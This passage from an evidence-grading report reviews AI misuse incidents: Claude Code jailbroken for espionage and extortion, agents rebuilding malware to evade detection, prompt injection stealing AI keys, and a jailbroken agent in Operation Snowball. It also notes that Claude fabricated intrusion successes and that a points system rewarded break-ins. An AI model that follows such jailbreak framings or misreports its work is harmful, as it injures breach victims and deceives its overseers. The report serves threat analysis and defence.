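The other two promises are harder to check. No outsider has confirmed that xAI tightened its review process. The July update may have gone through review, in which case the reviewers missed the old instructions, or it may not have required review. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, yet the faulty update stayed active for 16 hours in all, which is slow for a monitoring team meant to respond at any hour. In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, this time in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The posts show that harmful answers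 were still getting through, but they don't prove that xAI had no monitoring team.

### Similar cases at other companies

Two similar cases at other AI developers involved changes made by the companies themselves rather than by an intruder or a disobedient employee. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers, which the AI Futures Project traces to a line in the prompt asking for equal representation of different groups. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users excessively. Platformer says OpenAI made the change without telling users. The wiping request in Amazon Q is closer to the May case because someone changed a product's instructions without authority, but that person came from outside Amazon and had to wait for the company to ship a new version.

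An unauthorised edit at another company could easily go unnoticed. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and had promised to log changes, but this didn't cover the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Such a report records the prompt at one point in time, so it might not capture an edit like the one xAI described, which was gone within a day or so.

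## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of hackers was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. The hackers lied to Claude about what they were doing. Unlike whoever edited Grok's prompt that May, they did not change the product itself, so Claude was a misused system.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without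 human intervention. Nearly every public fact about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

### The extortion case that came first

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a cruder operation. A criminal known as GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. He gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely presented him as an authorised security tester working under support contracts. Claude scanned thousands of the access points that staff use to log in to their employers' networks remotely, helped him break in, and disguised his malware as Microsoft tools.

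The stolen data included patient records, bank details and social security numbers. Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, then wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own figures. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

The number of victims is less certain than most retellings suggest. Anthropic's report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations, while the company statement in The Hacker News (2025) says the criminal targeted at least 17. Some certainly lost data, since the report mentions thefts from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. Only Anthropic confirms this, so the case is grade 4.

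The US government has mentioned the case without adding evidence. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, raised it at a Senate hearing in March 2026 and listed nearly the same kinds of victim as Anthropic had. Defense One (2026) describes the operation as "China-run", but Anthropic's report doesn't link it to China, and in the report's reconstruction of the criminal's instructions, he asks for replies in Russian. Executive Gov, which also covered Gabbard's remarks, mentions no country.

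Anthropic also described who was in charge of the extortion case differently depending on the point it was making. In August, it said Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions for the extortionist. In November, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone, it said humans had been very much in the loop in the earlier case. Both statements could be true, but they differ in emphasis.

### Six phases

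GTG-1002 built a program to run its attacks. The program broke each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress, and used Claude's answers to decide what to ask for next. Claude operated ordinary hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, which many add-ons also use.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

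| Phase | What Claude did | What the human operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued the targets' systems, login methods and possible weaknesses, working on several targets at once | Reviewed the findings before any attack began |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it would work | Approved the use of that code to break in |
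| 4. Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the stolen credentials, and authorised their use and access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack, including the stolen credentials | Could use the records to resume work or brief colleagues |

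Anthropic gives typical timings for two of these phases. In phase 3, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the internal network. The human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In phase 5, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, where it copied account details, identified the most powerful accounts and created a new account so the attackers could return. The human spent five to twenty minutes reading Claude's summary and choosing what to keep.

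Anthropic found signs that, in the last phase, the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, banning their Claude accounts ended Claude's part in the campaign but not necessarily the intrusions. The victims would still have had to identify and change the stolen passwords, and find and remove the extra accounts.

### How the operators deceived Claude

Companies often hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester scans the same systems, tries the same flaws and uses many of the same tools as a thief, but has the company's permission. A model can't check whether its user has that permission.

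The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. This was a jailbreak, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. Their story resembles the extortionist's cover story and a claim that led to refusals in the Nx attack. GTG-1002 probably did better because its operators could adjust their story as they went, while the Nx malware had to work unattended on unfamiliar computers.

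Splitting the work among copies of Claude also helped the attackers hide their purpose. Only the framework and the people running it had the full plan. One copy might get a request to scan a range of addresses and another to check whether a password worked, and each request looked like routine technical work.

This explanation fits the early phases better than the later ones. A real tester might note that a database held sensitive files, but would have little reason to rank a client's secrets by their value to a spy. Anthropic mentions carefully written prompts and invented roles but doesn't explain how they got Claude to do that part of the work.

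The volume and persistence of the group's activity led to its detection. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress on 17 December 2025 that Anthropic detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity, and staff then spent ten days tracing and banning accounts. The monitoring stopped the campaign after some break-ins had succeeded.

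### What the figure of 80 to 90 per cent counts

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic has worded it in several ways. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an attack rather than decisions about targets and goals. Anthropic's shorter post, which has the same title, omits that qualification and says AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. Graham's written testimony applies the figure to the campaign's tasks and says the rest consisted of humans reviewing Claude's output and directing it.

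Anthropic inferred the figure from patterns of use. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Claude was also taking in far more data than it put out as text, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. The shorter post originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this the next day.

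This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself, because the attackers' own framework was sending the requests. The 80 to 90 per cent figure can't be derived from this evidence, and Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. The figure isn't simply a share of working time. If Claude's shortest times in Anthropic's two examples are paired with the human operators' shortest, and the longest with the longest, Claude accounts for about 95 to 97 per cent of the time spent.

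Even an exact count of tasks wouldn't show how much of the result the attackers owed to AI, for several reasons.

A count gives every task the same weight, so scanning one more server might count as much as deciding to break into a ministry. By the shorter post's estimate, humans made four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, including whether to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Counting only those decisions would attribute all of the work to humans.

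The percentage also seems to leave out the preparation. People built the framework that Claude needed to receive its tasks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls that framework the hardest part of the whole system.

Ordinary software could have done some of Claude's share of the work. Hackers have used automatic scanners and password crackers for decades, and these tools can also run for hours without a person. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

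Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing the campaign with what the same people could have done without Claude. Anthropic's closest attempt is Graham's estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. This is more useful than the percentage because it concerns the difference Claude made. But Graham called it preliminary, and it estimates how much labour Claude saved, not how many intrusions would have failed without it.

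### Where Claude fell short

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its claims, which used up some of the time it had saved them. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

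Graham also told Congress that the attack couldn't advance past certain points without human approval and that it used no techniques new to security professionals. Most of the attempted intrusions failed. The need for human approval makes the campaign consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that no AI system had carried out an attack from start to finish without human help, although Anthropic's shorter post describes a large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention".

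Claude's false reports of success also make it harder to tell which intrusions happened. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, and someone reading those logs could easily mistake an invented break-in for a real one. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" the handful of intrusions it counts, and it notified the affected organisations, which could then have checked their own systems. But it hasn't said how it validated the intrusions or what the organisations found.

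### The critics' case

Security firms that report an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' server addresses or file fingerprints. Other organisations use these to search their own networks for the same intruder. Anthropic's November report contained no indicators and named no victims.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report gave defenders nothing they could act on and that existing defences could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described, according to CyberScoop. A security consultant who posts as Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Another researcher, Daniel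 Card, told his followers that the report was "marketing guff".

Others doubted that Claude could have done so much. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who couldn't believe attackers were getting results from these models that nobody else could get. The article also questions how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better.

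Anthropic's account somewhat weakens Tentler's objection. The company said the attackers did run into the faults that frustrate everyone else, including made-up results, and that they had built special software and assigned people to check Claude's work. The point about the success rate is hard to assess without knowing how often human teams get into comparable targets. A spy agency might also be happy with a handful of break-ins if they included government agencies and major technology companies, as Anthropic says they did.

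The complaint about commercial interest is justified, since a report that Claude did the work of ten hackers also advertises Claude's abilities. Anthropic then advised security teams to try AI for defence and said that Claude's abilities made it crucial for that purpose. Anthropic had a political interest as well. In the same testimony, Graham asked Congress to keep advanced chips from China and to expand government testing of AI models, and a powerful Chinese espionage campaign strengthened the case for both.

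### Anthropic's answers, and the attribution to China

Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with, but didn't want to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but it doesn't help outsiders check the story, since neither man named a recipient who could vouch for it. Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise, according to Martin's (2026) *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*.

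Klein based the link to China on infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and on targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

The overlap with earlier hackers would be the strongest of these points, but Anthropic hasn't published the details. Office hours are weak evidence, because many countries share China's working day and a careful group could imitate it. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as groundless, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that lists corporate controversies.

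Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. Chinese state hackers could use their own private models without an American company watching, so she suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code did the work well and the operators expected to go undetected for a while. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Hunt.io later found servers on which other Chinese operators had used Claude Code alongside a Chinese model.

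### Why the core account is probably true

Critics mostly dispute how autonomous the campaign was and how much it mattered. Few argue that it didn't happen, and there are good reasons to think it did.

Anthropic runs the service and has the records of what the group asked Claude to do. It admitted that spies had fooled Claude and used it for about two weeks before anyone noticed, which is embarrassing for a company that presents itself as careful. If Anthropic had only wanted to advertise, it would probably have left out the invented passwords and the failed attacks. Graham also repeated the main points, sometimes in less dramatic language, under oath to Congress, where lying would have carried serious legal risks.

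The method was also plausible. Earlier in 2025, New York University researchers built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. GTG-1002 needed only a capable coding agent, some common tools and people willing to spend time connecting them.

This evidence does not support every number in Anthropic's account. A reader can accept that a group linked to China used Claude to break into several organisations and still regard the 80 to 90 per cent figure as a rough estimate by a company with a reason to prefer a high one.

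### Whether anyone else has confirmed it

MITRE, which runs the ATLAS catalogue, has added the campaign to ATT&CK, its older and better-known catalogue of hacking techniques. The entry sorts Claude's actions into standard categories, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or using stolen accounts, so defenders can compare the campaign with others. MITRE says the group has a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. The entry doesn't verify the case, because it adds no victims or indicators and every technique in it rests on the same single source.

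The US Congress also relied on Anthropic's findings. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "partially autonomous", a fairer description than most, but the letters it announces draw on those findings. Graham's testimony put them on the record under oath but did not add a second source for the intrusions.

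American intelligence agencies would be well placed to confirm Anthropic's account. In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its annual assessment of threats to the country. The agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat and say that AI could influence cyber operations, but they don't mention GTG-1002 in the section on cyber threats or the one on AI. This omission neither confirms Anthropic's account nor counts as evidence against it, because the agencies may have kept what they know secret.

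Some later accounts overstate how settled the case is. Rob Lee presents the campaign as established fact in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the SANS Institute, and says it had about 30 American targets, but Graham's written testimony describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

The campaign is grade 4. It ranks above grade 3 because Anthropic confirms that some intrusions succeeded and that the attackers took data. It falls short of grade 5 because no organisation has publicly identified itself as a victim, no government has published evidence of its own, and the sworn testimony, the congressional letters and the MITRE entry all rely on information from Anthropic. The grade could rise if even one victim described what it found in its own systems, or if a partner matched Anthropic's private indicators to an intrusion it had discovered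 itself.

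## Later intrusions, and evidence from attackers' own servers

Almost everything known about GTG-1002 came from Anthropic, but other sources have since provided evidence about similar attacks. Microsoft investigated a Russian group that Anthropic had also caught using Claude. Two other attackers left their working files exposed on the internet, where security researchers read them. Together, this is strong evidence that attackers use AI agents in real intrusions, but much weaker evidence for the largest reported thefts, most of which are still known only from one party's account.

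### GTG-20006 and the identity records

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-20006, which spied on Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. At least one of the group's operators speaks Russian. Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets, including some that appear only in the group's plans or scans. The count is imprecise, since the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

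In the confirmed thefts, the group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes at two or more makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. The largest theft was from a government technology authority in North Africa, which lost more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

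Stolen credentials explain much of this. At the North African authority, the group stole a login for the VPN that staff use to connect from outside, and used it to take over the server that controlled everyone's accounts. Anthropic doesn't describe what Claude did in that theft.

The group mainly used device code phishing to get into email accounts. Microsoft lets people sign in on a device without a proper keyboard by entering a short code on another device. An attacker can start a sign-in and persuade someone else to enter the code on Microsoft's real website, which signs the attacker in to that person's account. The trick works without AI, and Russian state hackers had used it since August 2024.

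AI took over much of the work around these methods. According to Anthropic, the group's agents researched and registered web addresses, sent phishing emails, watched for victims and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks under the operators' direction. The operators stepped in mostly to refine the agents' written instructions.

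The most novel part was a system for keeping malware hidden. When a security product starts detecting a piece of malware, attackers normally have to spend time changing it. GTG-20006 had agents test its malware against security products, then modify and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them, "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how quickly the agents did this or how often they succeeded.

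### What Microsoft's account confirms

On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) had already described one of the group's operations. The attackers tampered with guest WiFi at hotels and other venues to route visitors' traffic through their own servers. Some visitors then saw a fake update that installed malware, while others got a device code request. The malware could steal files and passwords, record keystrokes and switch on the microphone or camera.

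Microsoft found compromised networks in several countries. The security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the campaign on 23 July. ThaiCERT's notice *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), published four days later, mentions several US cities and places in India and Saudi Arabia.

Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts are consistent. In July, Microsoft didn't know how the attackers had got in, but it suspected a breach of services that many venues shared, because the affected networks had similar equipment and management systems. In September, Anthropic said the group had used administrators' logins to compromise at least three companies that run hotel WiFi. Anthropic also lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes malware disguised as "Cloud Sync Service". Both describe malware that stops the victim's security software from updating.

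Some of this agreement may come from the companies sharing information. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic refers to Microsoft's article. Microsoft and Anthropic also agree on who was responsible. Microsoft traces the attacks to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic only calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting", which may include Microsoft's. The evidence for the hotel attacks doesn't depend on Anthropic, because Microsoft observed the intrusions and malware, and ReliaQuest reported the activity before either company.

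Microsoft is much vaguer about AI. It says AI supported "a significant portion of these operations" but doesn't name a model or explain how it measured this. Its most specific evidence is a password-stealing program with code comments that explain how each part avoids detection and mention Microsoft's detection signatures. Microsoft thinks the programmer may have used AI to write it. Microsoft also saw the group rapidly revise its main malware. Both observations fit Anthropic's description of agents rebuilding malware, though a careful human programmer could also have written those comments.

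The hotel attacks are grade 5. Claude's large role in them is grade 4 because only Anthropic has described that role. The theft of the identity records is also grade 4 because Microsoft doesn't mention it.

### GTG-50014 and the 200 customers

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The suspects used different tools but worked in similar ways and had the same aims.

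The attackers usually got in with exposed credentials or ones they had tricked employees into revealing. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, then used TruffleHog, an ordinary scanning tool, to search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Those credentials, together with stolen GitHub keys, gave him access in most of his confirmed breaches.

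AI mattered more once the attackers were inside. They gave Claude a login and a general goal, such as retrieving customer data, and Claude explored the system, wrote and ran scripts, and kept trying until it finished. Anthropic says the attackers often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. Not having to understand them saves a thief time, because every company arranges its data differently.

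In one breach, an affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to other businesses and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens can give access to an account without its password. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work". It doesn't explain how it worked this out, or whether the statement covers the theft of the customers' data as well as the tokens.

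The number of customers is a poor measure of AI's contribution, because the supplier held all of their data and a person with the same access could also have reached it. AI probably made the theft faster and let fewer people carry it out. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the same criminals needed for such an attack before they had Claude.

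A different breach of a software supplier affected thousands of customer organisations. The attacker got in through cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an outsider run code in another user's browser. Claude then helped him understand the supplier's systems, create access tokens with more privileges and build tools to export data in bulk.

Other large numbers in the report need careful reading because the attackers may not have copied all the data they could access. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published the data online to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of customers' electric car chargers, which Anthropic reports only as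 a claim.

The criminals also stole keys for AI services from their victims. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. The key's owner paid for the AI, and the activity appeared to come from the owner's account.

Anthropic has published indicators of compromise for GTG-50014, but it doesn't name the victims, so readers can't match its descriptions to breaches that companies have disclosed. The case is grade 4.

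### Attacks on AI companies, and a group with two students

A third criminal operation in Anthropic's report used prompt injection against real victims, unlike the EchoLeak research. A Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI company's automated sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. This exposed the credentials stored there, including the company's working keys for several AI providers. The actor then used the stolen keys to keep attacking the company and others.

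Over about four days, similar attacks from the same infrastructure targeted roughly thirty AI companies. Anthropic doesn't say how many lost anything. The actor wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Several other actors used prompt injection to take keys from online services that used LiteLLM, whereas the March attack on LiteLLM relied on tampered packages. The sandbox theft is a hijack at grade 4 because Anthropic confirms the keys were stolen but doesn't identify the company.

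Anthropic argues from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. That claim is hard to judge, as GTG-10007, one of its examples of how far attackers have automated their work, shows. The group's Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Their agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Claude may have let the operators do the work of a larger team, but they weren't beginners. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

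The report also can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they aren't typical of misuse.

### The DeepSeek agent that exposed its owner

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another attacker because of a mistake by his own AI agent. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, used Telegram to give orders to an agent running on DeepSeek. Following one of his commands, the agent started a file server in his home folder, which let anyone read his attack scripts, target lists, session logs and passwords for AI services.

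Unit 42 reports that he tried to exploit more than 460 targets, and it confirms data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 other systems. Secondary accounts disagree about how much of this the AI did. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes him as using DeepSeek to compromise systems autonomously and links the AI-driven attacks to data theft.

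Unit 42's detailed findings contradict this. The 460 targets include both those the agent attacked and those the attacker attacked directly, and Unit 42 doesn't give separate totals. All 14 confirmed successes came from what it calls manual campaigns, in which the attacker used conventional scanners and scripts. The agent did not fully compromise any of its targets.

According to the logs of a session on 7 May, the agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort and compared ten kinds of product. It chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks, partly because some published attack code was popular on GitHub.

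The agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations in China and probed roughly 40, of which three ran vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that let anyone upload a file without logging in. One of the three had forms, but they all required a login. The agent checked more than 50 other installations and found no suitable form. The recovered record ends there. Unit 42 found no instructions from the attacker after the first task, though some could be missing.

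The agent chose a target, failed and chose another, which ordinary attack scripts rarely do unless someone has programmed the alternatives. But Unit 42 overstates the result when it says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, since a simple script could check the version numbers of about 40 systems in far less time than that. Unit 42 also says the agent failed narrowly and would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. That is plausible, but requiring a login is an ordinary precaution.

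The successful attacks described as "manual" may still have involved AI. The attacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, permission to work in the folders where he developed attack code. Unit 42 sees a connection between those folders and the successful campaigns, but it recovered no chats showing what Codex did there. The attacker also attacked a list of hosts in bulk. The list was deleted, and Unit 42 couldn't determine how many hosts were on it, so there may be more victims than the confirmed total.

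OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This supports the claim that the attacker tried OpenAI's models but doesn't confirm the thefts, which are grade 4 because only Unit 42 confirms them. The DeepSeek agent's own attempts are grade 3.

### Operation Snowball

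On 8 November 2026, Malbear Labs, a non-profit group that studies malware, published a case in which an agent had more success. During a routine search, Malbear had found an attacker's unprotected folder containing the agent's own reports and more than 70 session transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes the attack, which Malbear named Operation Snowball, as lasting over two weeks and targeting a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used its data centres and cloud services.

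The agent used a model called DeepSeek Flash. The attacker had given it a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts, which shows that the jailbreak worked on that model for these tasks, but other models might have responded differently.

The human's instructions were brief. He chose which part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits, asked about the weaknesses the agent had found and sent messages such as "Go on". Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, says the human mostly checked progress and set the next goal, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. Someone also had to build the framework and write the jailbreak, so much of the human work doesn't appear in these messages.

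The agent got into the provider through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, which telecoms companies use to run phone services. Cisco had released a fix in August. The agent then used two older flaws, listed in 2013 and 2020, to reach more of the network. When security software blocked one attack, the agent changed its approach without asking the operator. It also wrote a replacement for a tool for carrying traffic between networks after the software blocked the original.

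These transcripts are better evidence of autonomy than a count of requests because they show what the human asked for and what the agent did next. They are weaker evidence of what the victims lost than of autonomy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the transcripts showed the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and account data from a healthcare organisation. The agent also reported that it had reached millions of patient records in a database that still had its original password. Malbear's post doesn't say whether anyone checked this with a victim or how much data left the network.

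Agents can wrongly report success, as Claude did with passwords in the GTG-1002 campaign. In Operation Snowball, the instructions presented hacking as a game and awarded points for break-ins, up to 50 for a server and 2,000 for a security platform. Pham found that the agent had collected 3,725 points. Such scoring could encourage an agent to report successes it hadn't achieved, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

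Press accounts have claimed more than Malbear's evidence shows. Știrile ProTV describes the 13 organisations as compromised, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that the post doesn't establish whether the agent breached all of them. The telecoms provider remains unnamed, and Amar Ujala, an Indian newspaper, reports that no third party has checked the scale of the patient data.

AndreyEx's *CISA сообщает, что критическая уязвимость Cisco RCE активно используется в атаках* reports that the US agency CISA has since listed the BroadWorks flaw as one that attackers use. The listing doesn't verify that this agent stole anything. CISA added the flaw on 10 November, two days after Malbear's post, and may have relied on that post.

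The break-in at the telecoms provider is grade 4 because Malbear could follow it in the transcripts. The claim about millions of patient records is grade 3 until someone establishes that the records were real and that the agent reached them.

### How the four cases compare

The table counts a breach as confirmed if the main source confirms it, even when nobody else has.

| | GTG-20006 | GTG-50014 | DeepSeek agent | Operation Snowball |
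|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, from its own records | Anthropic, from its own records | Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, from the attacker's server | Malbear Labs, from the attacker's server |
| Targets | More than 20 organisations | Many companies, with no total given | More than 460, by agent and by hand | A telecoms provider and 13 organisations it hosted |
| Confirmed breaches | Email at 8 or more organisations, 3 or more WiFi companies and a government authority | Several companies, including one that held data for about 200 affected customers | 3 organisations lost data and 11 systems ran the attacker's commands | The telecoms provider; the number of others is unclear |
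| Human part | Chose targets, directed intrusions and refined the agents' instructions | Set goals, supplied logins and made ransom demands | Set the agent's task and ran the successful attacks | Built the framework, chose the network and checked progress |
| AI part | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, and helped with intrusions and sorting data | Explored systems, wrote scripts and extracted data | Chose targets and tried to break in, but failed | Broke in, moved through the network and worked around defences |
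| Independent support | Microsoft and ReliaQuest for the hotel attacks | None that identifies a victim | OpenAI for attempted use of its models, not the thefts | None for the patient records |

Critics of the GTG-1002 report objected that outsiders couldn't verify an AI company's claims about its own product. That objection applies most strongly to GTG-50014, where Anthropic is the source for the breaches, the link to ShinyHunters and how much Claude did. The published indicators don't let a reader check that 200 customers lost data. In GTG-20006, the objection applies to the identity records and the details of Claude's work, but not to whether the hotel attacks happened.

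That objection has less force against the DeepSeek case. Unit 42 has security products to sell, and outsiders still depend on its reading of the server. But it published the agent's failures in detail, even though they undercut its own headline about an autonomous hacking campaign. In Operation Snowball, Malbear is a non-profit and doesn't sell the model, so commercial interest is less of a concern. However, the largest claim comes from an AI agent's report on its own success. A statement from the healthcare organisation would do more to confirm or refute that claim than another reading of the transcripts.

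Evidence from exposed servers also overrepresents careless attackers. CloudSEK, another security firm, reconstructed an operation against cryptocurrency wallets in the same way, after its operator left a home folder open. Attackers who protect their files don't leave researchers this kind of record, and they may use AI more skilfully or hardly at all.

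## AI systems used to manipulate people

Governments, companies and researchers have used AI systems to influence people. Experiments provide strong evidence that AI can persuade people, and AI companies' own investigations provide evidence that it is being used to do so secretly. There is almost no direct evidence that this secret use has changed minds. Discussions of AI manipulation often treat these three claims as one.

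### How persuasive AI is in a controlled test

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants recruited online.

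In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. Software chose the partner at random, and participants weren't told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The persuading models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved people about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a larger shift than any group of humans produced.

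| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

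The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, more claims were associated with more persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

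Fake accounts in covert campaigns mostly post short comments. In that format, AI may be no more persuasive than a trained debater, but it is much cheaper and can write to thousands of people at once.

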